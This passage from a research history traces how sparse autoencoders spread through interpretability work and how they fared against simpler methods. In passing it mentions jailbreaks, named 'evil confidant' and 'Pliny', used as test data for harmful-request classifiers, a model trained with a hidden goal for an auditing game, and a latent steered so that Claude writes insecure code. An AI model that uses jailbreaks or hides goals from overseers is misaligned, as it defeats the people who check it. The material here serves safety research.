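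### When the supplier also hires and mentors

The field of interpretability is so small that one lab can employ a large share of its researchers, and lab staff also mentor newcomers. By contrast, DuPont did not supervise the biologists who used its mice. Microsoft employs many computer scientists, but it could hardly have hired or trained a large share of the authors in a database of more than a million.

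In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced the careers of AI researchers through 786,118 papers. They found a growing net flow from universities to companies. Researchers who worked on deep learning or had more citations were more likely to leave. When they compared those who left with similar researchers who stayed, they found that moving to a company raised the influence of a researcher's work at first, but the gain shrank over time.

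They also argue, without measuring the effect, that company software such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch made deep learning much easier to adopt and strengthened an approach that needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. In their view, large technology companies can afford to give such tools away partly because they later recruit people who learned to use the tools. But the company tools may only have sped up a change already under way, since universities had built the first deep learning frameworks, Theano and Caffe, as the paper notes.

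Working with company researchers may also make outside researchers' work less novel. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared conference papers by academic, company and mixed teams. It scored a paper as more novel if its references combined earlier work in more unusual ways. The median academic paper in 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Papers by mixed teams were less novel than those by academic teams, although they were cited more.

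This fits the worry that lab mentors pull outsiders towards the lab's own interests, but doesn't establish that they do. Liang and colleagues describe teams that chose to work together, so academics who already preferred mainstream topics may have been the most likely to find company partners. Students in a mentoring programme may also differ from both the academics and their company partners.

The theory behind the mouse study gives another reason to expect less widening in interpretability. Murray and colleagues assume that academics decide for themselves what to work on. A researcher wants to take the obvious next step in a project with probability α, and that step succeeds with probability p. Openness adds a probability φ that, if the first researcher prefers to do something else, another one will hear of the step and take it. The chance of progress is then:

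[α + (1 − α)φ]p

If α is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the chance is 30% without openness and rises to 40% with φ at 0.5. The whole gain comes from people who are free to drop their own plans for somebody else's idea. A professor with secure funding can do that, but a student who has three months with a mentor and hopes for a job on the mentor's team afterwards has much less freedom.

The finding most likely to apply to interpretability is that easier access brings in new people. This effect depends mainly on cost, and training SAEs is expensive, as breeding a new mouse was. The 30% rise in citations is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in interpretability. DuPont gave way to outside pressure when researchers didn't expect it, whereas a lab may release a tool when interest is already rising.

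The slow growth of this effect may only partly carry over to language models, because a model can look outdated within a year or two, while a mouse with a particular genetic defect can be useful for decades. Still, researchers continue to use Gemma 2, which suggests that a release can influence which model they choose well after better ones exist.

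## How sparse autoencoders spread in 2023 and 2024

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular before AI labs released large sets of them. Two papers drew attention to the method in autumn 2023, and people outside the labs shared trained SAEs for a small model in early 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind released theirs that summer. Those releases can't have caused the earlier interest, though papers and advice from a lab could have.

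### Two papers in autumn 2023

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic produced superposition in tiny artificial networks. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published in September 2023, which reported SAEs for two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, none of which is a frontier lab.

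"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored its latents with a method from OpenAI. A language model describes each latent, then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will respond to other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, where 1 would be perfect. The first five latents at one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In early layers, the average score was well above that of neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. By layer 4, independent component analysis, one of those two methods, did about as well, and in the final layer sparse autoencoders were hardly better than the alternatives.

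Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether they could use latents to pinpoint the cause of a behaviour. The model had to finish a sentence in which Alice, out shopping with Bob, gives somebody a snack. They recorded the latents' values on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied these values into the original run a few latents at a time. Moving the prediction towards Vanessa took fewer and smaller changes this way than it did with directions found by principal component analysis.

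"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) came with public code, so anyone with a graphics card could repeat the work. The research itself relied on earlier public releases: EleutherAI's Pythia weights and OpenAI's method for scoring explanations of neurons.

Anthropic followed on 4 October with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. The team trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that a typical latent was interpretable, and that several latents had specific functions that no single neuron had. They also acknowledged the independent work by Cunningham's group.

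Along with the paper, Anthropic published web pages showing which texts activated each latent in 90 SAEs and how that latent affected the model's next word. An appendix gave advice on training SAEs. An outside researcher could look through thousands of latents and then try the method on another model.

The paper also explained why the team had given up on the alternative of building models without superposition. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and the text is equally often in one of four situations, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to split its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2,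 or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two meanings, even without superposition, and Anthropic had seen the same result in its experiments.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms for finding sparse explanations but chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because SAEs cope with very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might find concepts that the language model itself can't read from its activations. Outside researchers who read their paper therefore had a reason to prefer SAEs that was unrelated to free tools.

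### SAEs for GPT-2 from outside the labs

In May 2024, Anthropic's team wrote that the two papers had caused great excitement and a flurry of further work. The team was not a neutral observer, but outsiders were building on the papers by then.

In February 2024, Bloom shared one of the early sets of trained SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. There were 12, one for each layer of the smallest GPT-2, an open OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers had already studied extensively. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents. Replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer. Bloom put the weights on Hugging Face and the training code on GitHub, with a tutorial and suggestions for beginners' projects.

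Bloom's post is unusually direct evidence that a lab's advice changed what an outsider did. Many latents in an SAE stop activating during training and never recover, because ordinary training no longer adjusts them. Anthropic's January 2024 update described "ghost gradients", an extra term in the loss that pushes these dead latents towards whatever the SAE still fails to reconstruct. Bloom heard of the update a week before posting, and the time he needed to train one SAE fell from 20 hours to three.

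The advice helped Bloom less than he first thought. His slow run used 50,000 latents and a billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text, while the fast one used 25,000 latents and 300 million tokens. The amount of computation is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so the fast run needed about 6.7 times less, which accounts for the whole gain in speed. Ghost gradients were supposed to make the smaller run good enough, but a mistake in the code had kept them from working properly. A reader was able to find the mistake within a day of publication because Bloom had released his code. Bloom ran new tests and found that using fewer latents had also reduced the number of dead ones.

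The set was also cheap to train. Bloom estimated that a 20-hour run might cost about $10 on a rented graphics card, so all 12 SAEs would have cost less than $20 at the faster rate, not counting failed attempts and his own time. Outsiders who wanted to study a model as small as GPT-2 didn't need a lab to pay for the computation. A release like this mostly saved them the trouble of learning to train SAEs well.

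Bloom's project still had ties to an AI lab. He did it in MATS, and his mentors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, were both on DeepMind's interpretability team. Philanthropic grants through Manifund and Lightspeed Grants funded the work. Another project from the same MATS cohort, *Attention SAEs scale to GPT-2 Small*, extended the method to the outputs of the model's attention layers. It also released its SAEs, in the hope of helping related research already under way.

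Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists five more sets of SAEs from 2024, only one of them from a frontier lab: one from Bloom in February, attention SAEs in March, one from Apollo Research in May, one from OpenAI in June and another from Bloom in July.

### SAE Lens and Neuronpedia

Two shared tools made these sets easier to use. One of them, SAE Lens, is a free software library for loading trained SAEs, training new ones and making a page of example texts for each latent. Bloom maintains it with David Chanin, and it seems to have grown out of the code Bloom released in February. Researchers no longer had to write separate software for each group's SAEs, and groups had an obvious place to put new ones.

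Johnny Lin created the website Neuronpedia in summer 2023, originally as a reference work on GPT-2's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and data from Nanda. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a game with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players explained what neurons responded to. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's.

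In early 2024, Lin took Bloom's advice and closed the game to focus on serving researchers. In *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, he and Bloom offered to host models, data and pages of latents for people who worked with SAEs. Lin worked full-time on the engineering and design, while Bloom helped set the direction.

Lin rebuilt his working site about neurons around SAEs months before OpenAI or DeepMind had released any, which shows how much interest in SAEs there already was. But he also thought the site's game served only one narrow research question, and he might have dropped it even if SAEs had been less popular.

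Philanthropists paid for most of this, as far as the public record shows. On an old Neuronpedia fundraising page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin thanks the Manifund team as his first donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, then paid for a year of work. Lin has since also credited the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. He lists OpenAI's Superalignment team among the most important contributors too, but he only describes it contributing data and code.

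A few people outside the labs built the shared infrastructure for sparse autoencoders with charitable funding. DeepMind later benefited from it when Lin, Bloom and their colleague Curt Tigges helped with the Gemma Scope demo, tools and teaching materials.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In early 2024, nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. On 21 May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that they could, using three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. For all three, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

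Some of the latents were surprisingly abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Another responded to insecure computer code. When the team fixed this latent at five times its highest value in ordinary text, Claude wrote a program with a classic security flaw that it otherwise avoided. The team also asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally replied that it had, although such a model can't do this. When the team turned up a latent for inner conflict, Claude repeated the word and replied that it couldn't forget it.

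Templeton and colleagues also ran a small comparison with a simpler method, computing steering vectors for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find each latent. They couldn't interpret these vectors from the texts that activated them, and most of the vectors didn't steer the model as intended. This is weak evidence about how the simpler method performs with many examples, and they wrote that it remained to be seen whether the autoencoder's advantage mattered in practice.

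Anthropic's 2024 paper "Scaling Monosemanticity" also reported faults in its SAEs. In the largest one, 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million in use. The researchers thought they might have missed most of the concepts in the one layer they studied, which could hold orders of magnitude more than they had found. They said that finding all the concepts in every layer would require far more computation than training Claude had taken, and would be untenable without better methods.

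Outsiders could browse the latents on a website but, unlike with Bloom's release, they got nothing they could run. The paper cites safety and competition as reasons for keeping Claude proprietary and for omitting the model's size and the units on some graphs. The decision to withhold even graph units suggests that the team was never likely to release the SAEs themselves.

### GPT-4 and OpenAI's smaller SAEs

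OpenAI's paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), came about two weeks later. The team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. Their main change was to the sparsity rule.

The penalty on total strength in early SAEs shrinks the latents, and a single latent shows by how much. If its true strength is a, training picks the strength f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. Every active latent comes out too weak by the same amount. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and simply kept the k largest entries:

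f = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here b is a learned offset, and TopK sets all but the k largest numbers to zero. A researcher can choose k directly instead of trying different values of λ. The team also found ways to reduce the number of dead latents, so only 7% were dead in its largest SAE. That left about 15 million in use, more than in Anthropic's SAE, which was twice the size.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gave an early warning that a common measure of SAE quality could mislead. The measure compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, but deleting the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicted text equally well. Matching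 GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

They also fitted a formula to the reconstruction error for GPT-4, where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. With n latents, of which k are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 and n = 16 million, the two terms are about 0.10 and 0.20, and adding latents shrinks only the first. If the formula holds beyond the sizes OpenAI tested, an SAE with k = 32 would fail to reconstruct about a fifth of the variation in activations, however large it became. The team suggested that activations may contain noise, or some structure other than sparse directions. By June 2024, there was therefore reason to doubt that SAEs would give a complete account of a model.

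OpenAI released its training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for viewing latents from both GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders could use the code to train SAEs on any open model. They could also use the GPT-2 SAEs to compare the new design with Bloom's on the same model. For GPT-4, they could only look at examples, much as with Claude.

### Gemma Scope

On 31 July 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Gemma Scope covered three places in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward sublayer, and the running total that each layer passes to the next. Earlier work on models of this size had usually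 covered a single layer.

| Gemma 2 model | Places covered | Latents per SAE | Number of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3 in each of 26 layers | about 16,000 and 66,000 | 156 |
| 9B | 3 in each of 42 layers | about 16,000 and 131,000 | 252 |
| 2B and 9B | One middle layer each | Four further sizes, up to 524,000 | 8 |
| 2B and 9B | Three layers each | About 1 million | 6 |
| 27B | Three layers | About 131,000 | 3 |
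| 9B, chat version | Three layers | about 16,000 and 131,000 | 6 |

The first two rows alone add up to 408 SAEs, which explains the "more than 400" in the announcement. Most of these SAEs come in several versions that differ in how many latents are active at a time, and all the versions together number over 2,000. The release also includes transcoders for every layer of the 2B model. In total, Lieberum and colleagues counted more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

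Storing activations from so many places filled the 20 pebibytes of disk space. The activations for one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. The team stored the data instead of running the model again each time because it calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days would cost at most a tenth as much as generating it once more.

DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope reported using about 15% as much computation as Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the computation used to run a larger model whose predictions Gemma learned to imitate. The paper reported over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. These figures agree under a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15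 × 10²³ operations. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10²³. Fifteen percent of that is 6.5 × 10²², or about 21% of the GPT-3 total.

Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 cost very little to train, but this release took a fifth of GPT-3's training budget, which hardly any university group could have spent on a tool. The release therefore mattered most for studies that need SAEs at every layer.

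Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer, but they don't capture every concept. At most places in the 9B model, the largest SAE has about 131,000 latents. Anthropic had used 34 million for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and still believed it had missed most of the concepts there, though Sonnet is presumably a much larger model, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Gemma Scope's SAEs worked best on mathematical exercises and worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

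DeepMind released its SAEs for Gemma 2 under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, change and even sell them as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 itself comes under Google's own licence, so people who use the SAEs with the model must accept those terms too. DeepMind also tested the SAEs with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which halves the memory they need, and the results hardly changed. This helps people who want to load many SAEs at once on modest hardware.

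### Signs of use

It is hard to find out how many people used the released SAEs. Hugging Face hosts Bloom's SAEs, but according to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, it doesn't track downloads for them. Even an accurate download count would be hard to interpret, because an automated experiment can download the same file hundreds of times, and a student can write a whole thesis using a file downloaded once.

At the end of March 2025, Lin reported that Neuronpedia held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and other directions, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Gemma Scope alone could account for about half of the latents. These figures give a rough idea of how much material was available, but they don't measure how many researchers used the site, because most of the explanations must have come from language models, not visitors.

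Projects from the training programmes are better evidence, because each one takes someone months of work. Cunningham's paper listed MATS among its affiliations, and the winter 2023–24 cohort produced both Bloom's SAEs and the attention SAEs. All three came before the labs' summer releases. They show that newcomers were taking up SAEs in response to papers, mentors and one another's code.

Labs also borrowed from outsiders and from each other. OpenAI used Anthropic's 2023 design as its baseline. DeepMind initialized each encoder as the transpose of the decoder, a method that Anthropic and OpenAI had both described a few months earlier. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude, had earlier written the imitation of Anthropic's latent pages that Bloom used for his own SAEs.

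Outside teams were still using Gemma Scope in 2026, as in the studies described earlier, which is the clearest sign that it spread. These studies show that people built on the particular SAEs DeepMind had trained, not just on the idea of SAEs, though individual examples can't show how popular Gemma Scope was.

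## Tests against simpler methods and DeepMind's change of course

When DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, researchers could measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduced a model's activations. They had much less evidence that SAEs were better than simpler methods at any practical task. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams, including DeepMind's own, used Gemma Scope to test this on three kinds of task. The results were mostly bad for SAEs.

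### Sparsity and reconstruction

Early SAE papers mostly compared designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Researchers can compute both numbers for any SAE without human raters, labelled examples or a list of the true concepts, which nobody has. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how the field advances through small comparisons on proxy measures, where one team changes the sparsity penalty or the activation function and reports a better score, and later teams build on the winning design.

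Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) object in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that such measures are easy to optimise but don't necessarily match the goal of understanding a model. Reconstruction error depends on the size of the missing part of an activation, not its meaning. Suppose that recognising a harmful request depends on a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations. An SAE that reproduces 90% of the variation but loses that direction would score better than one that reproduces 80% and keeps it, even though only the second would help anyone find harmful requests.

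Neither greater sparsity nor better reconstruction guarantees a more useful SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents made better classifiers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes practical tasks, reports that Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their latents in nested groups, separated concepts much better despite slightly worse reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones classified text slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

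The DeepMind team ran into the same difficulty with a design of its own. Gemma Scope's training penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. A pair of latents in which one fires on 20% of tokens and the other never fires costs the same as a pair in which each fires on 10%. This leaves room for latents that fire very often and seem to mean nothing in particular. Smith and colleagues therefore tried a penalty that also grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency pᵢ. Up to a constant factor, it is:

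penalty = Σ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ/p₀)

With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the uneven pair and 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 for the even pair, so training now favors the even pair. The change largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. The team couldn't tell whether this was an improvement, because it hadn't tried the new SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing, and training might have split each obscure latent into several rarer ones that were just as obscure.

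Smith and colleagues also warn against judging an SAE by the average interpretability of its latents. They imagine an SAE in which most latents each respond to a particular pair of words, while a few unreadable latents do the rest of the reconstruction. If 3,000 out of 100,000 latents were unreadable, 97% would look clear, but the unreadable ones would do most of the reconstruction on any given text. The researchers recommend giving more weight to latents that fire more often.

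### Detecting harmful requests

The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something that simpler tools didn't. It looked for a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The task had to have objective answers, matter to other people, and give SAEs a reasonable chance of doing well.

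The team built classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak disguised it and the model complied. The team trained the classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to ignore these patterns and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

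| | Training and validation | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Requests that only look toxic, and an internal set of chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated string of characters | Two prompts not used in training, "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |
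| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Because of the last kind of instruction, a classifier couldn't succeed just by looking for dangerous words. For example, a request to count the words in a bomb recipe contains the same words as the recipe.

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the shifted set. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data.

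Probes that combined several latents could fit it. The post's summary puts the number needed at about 20, although its detailed results show most of the gap closing from five latents onwards. Contrary to the team's prediction, these probes did distinctly worse on the shifted set, while the dense probe's performance barely dropped.

The SAEs may have performed worse than the dense probe because the team had originally trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs without real conversations. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones by briefly training them further on the same data. Both methods helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

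The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. Compared with using the original activations, this lowered AUROC by at most about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request. On the shifted set it lowered AUROC by 0.048, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. The dense probe had put fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of requests in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions. The SAEs had lost information that hardly mattered for the training examples but did matter for new ones.

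Smith and colleagues offered several reasons for the poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a handful of latents from even a perfect SAE would detect it poorly. The SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. They may also have had latents for both accidental and relevant patterns, with nothing to steer a sparse probe toward the relevant ones. The team guessed that several of these played a part.

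The SAEs did help find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by checking the punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences, and said it might never have noticed the problem if it had used only linear probes and hadn't read through the examples. The cleaning presumably improved the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

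Researchers can check data this way even for a model that has no SAEs. The flaw is in the text, so they can look for it with Gemma 2 and then use the cleaned data on a larger model.

### Probing on 113 datasets

DeepMind's experiment covered only one task, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, including the usual linear probe and small neural networks, would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. Choosing on validation data guards against luck, because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some apparent wins.

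With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured a few meaningful latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, SAEs did not improve results in any of these conditions. The team repeated its core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs.

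It also tested the probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, and the SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. One task was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

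Anthropic had earlier reported that SAEs were slightly better than linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Its SAE classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their wins had depended on limiting the ordinary probes to the last token.

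The study also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets, as DeepMind's team did. One latent's classifications differed from many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and were often right. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary linear probe also identified many of the mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them, presumably because the SAE had learned it without seeing those labels.

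### Removing knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make a model forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested it on multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions. They picked latents that activated often on dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set each one to a negative value whenever it became active.

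Setting a latent to zero had no effect. When the researchers did this to one that responded to text about evolution and natural selection, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with more than 99% probability. When they set the latent to about −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence. They couldn't say whether destroying knowledge is easier or more desirable than replacing it with something false.

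The rival method, RMU, retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but the SAE did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to do less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the way they are used, would have to change a great deal to succeed at this task. RMU also had a side effect on the older Gemma model, which chose option A on 62% of the questions.

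But in March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* proposed a different rule for suppressing latents and reported that it preserved harmless knowledge better than both earlier methods.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare ways of detecting a concept in text and ways of making a model write about it (steering). They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. To score steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

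| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

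These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. SAEs detected concepts much less well than a count of words, unless the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent. SAEs steered better than linear probes but worse than the difference between averages, the simplest kind of steering vector, which beat them on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting worked far better than either SAEs or the simple vector.

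Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores partly reflected poor automatically generated descriptions of the latents. Later studies support this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) filtered latents by their effect on the model's output. After filtering, at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs did better than every other method that edits activations, and at another layer they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a different selection rule and raised the average steering score for SAEs on a small Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399.

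In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They report that the best of these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually less well than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. This shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but a user may not find a good one for a particular concept.

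### Who ran the tests

The outside tests were less independent of DeepMind than a reader of the March 2025 post might think. Nanda was the senior author of the probing study, and Rajamanoharan, from his team, advised on it. Arthur Conmy, also on the team, co-wrote the paper on unlearning. Both projects were part of the MATS training programme, and DeepMind's researchers mentored the newcomers who found these faults with SAEs, as they had mentored newcomers who built them. Wu and colleagues worked at Stanford and in another research group, but thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents.

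The releases helped too. Wu and colleagues explained that they preferred models with existing SAEs because this saved the cost of training new ones.

### The strongest results in favour

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced which latents cause a particular behaviour and how they affect one another. They also used latents to correct classifiers with a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents a classifier relies on and switches off those irrelevant to the task. One of their classifiers predicted professions from short biographies and had learned to rely partly on gender. SHIFT reduced this reliance without the labelled examples separating gender from profession that most other methods would need.

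Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. In the comments on DeepMind's post, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thought SHIFT addressed a problem that hardly any other technique could solve.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and other researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. SAEs helped them do so. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) points out that the investigators had a set of documents that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious ones used to train the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. Marks said that an ordinary search by meaning had also worked well.

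SAEs have also revealed things researchers weren't looking for. Researchers used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing, and that this representation affects whether it admits ignorance. They also used transcoders to find signs that a model plans ahead. A linear probe couldn't easily have led to either discovery.

### What the team concluded

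Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment was disheartening but not enough on its own to make them change direction. They changed direction because the studies of probing, unlearning and steering had also gone badly, while most of the successes involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

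The team therefore put fundamental research on SAEs aside "for the moment". It thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would. It planned to study other questions, such as how training changes a model and how models reason step by step.

DeepMind's team still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and regarded Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. It did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everybody should stop working on them. It wanted future research to find out why SAEs fail at practical tasks, and to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. The team admitted that it couldn't easily tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, and said it might return to SAEs if someone made substantial progress on their main problems.

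The team's remark that the field was over-invested was more speculative. The team argued that so much effort made most sense when SAEs might have transformed the rest of interpretability, which now looked less likely. They didn't estimate how much of the field's effort had gone into SAEs, or how much would have been right. The experiments show how well the method worked, but judging over-investment also requires knowing what the same people could have achieved with something else. The effort could also have been reasonable in 2023, before anybody had these results, and too much by March 2025.

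### Objections to the experiment

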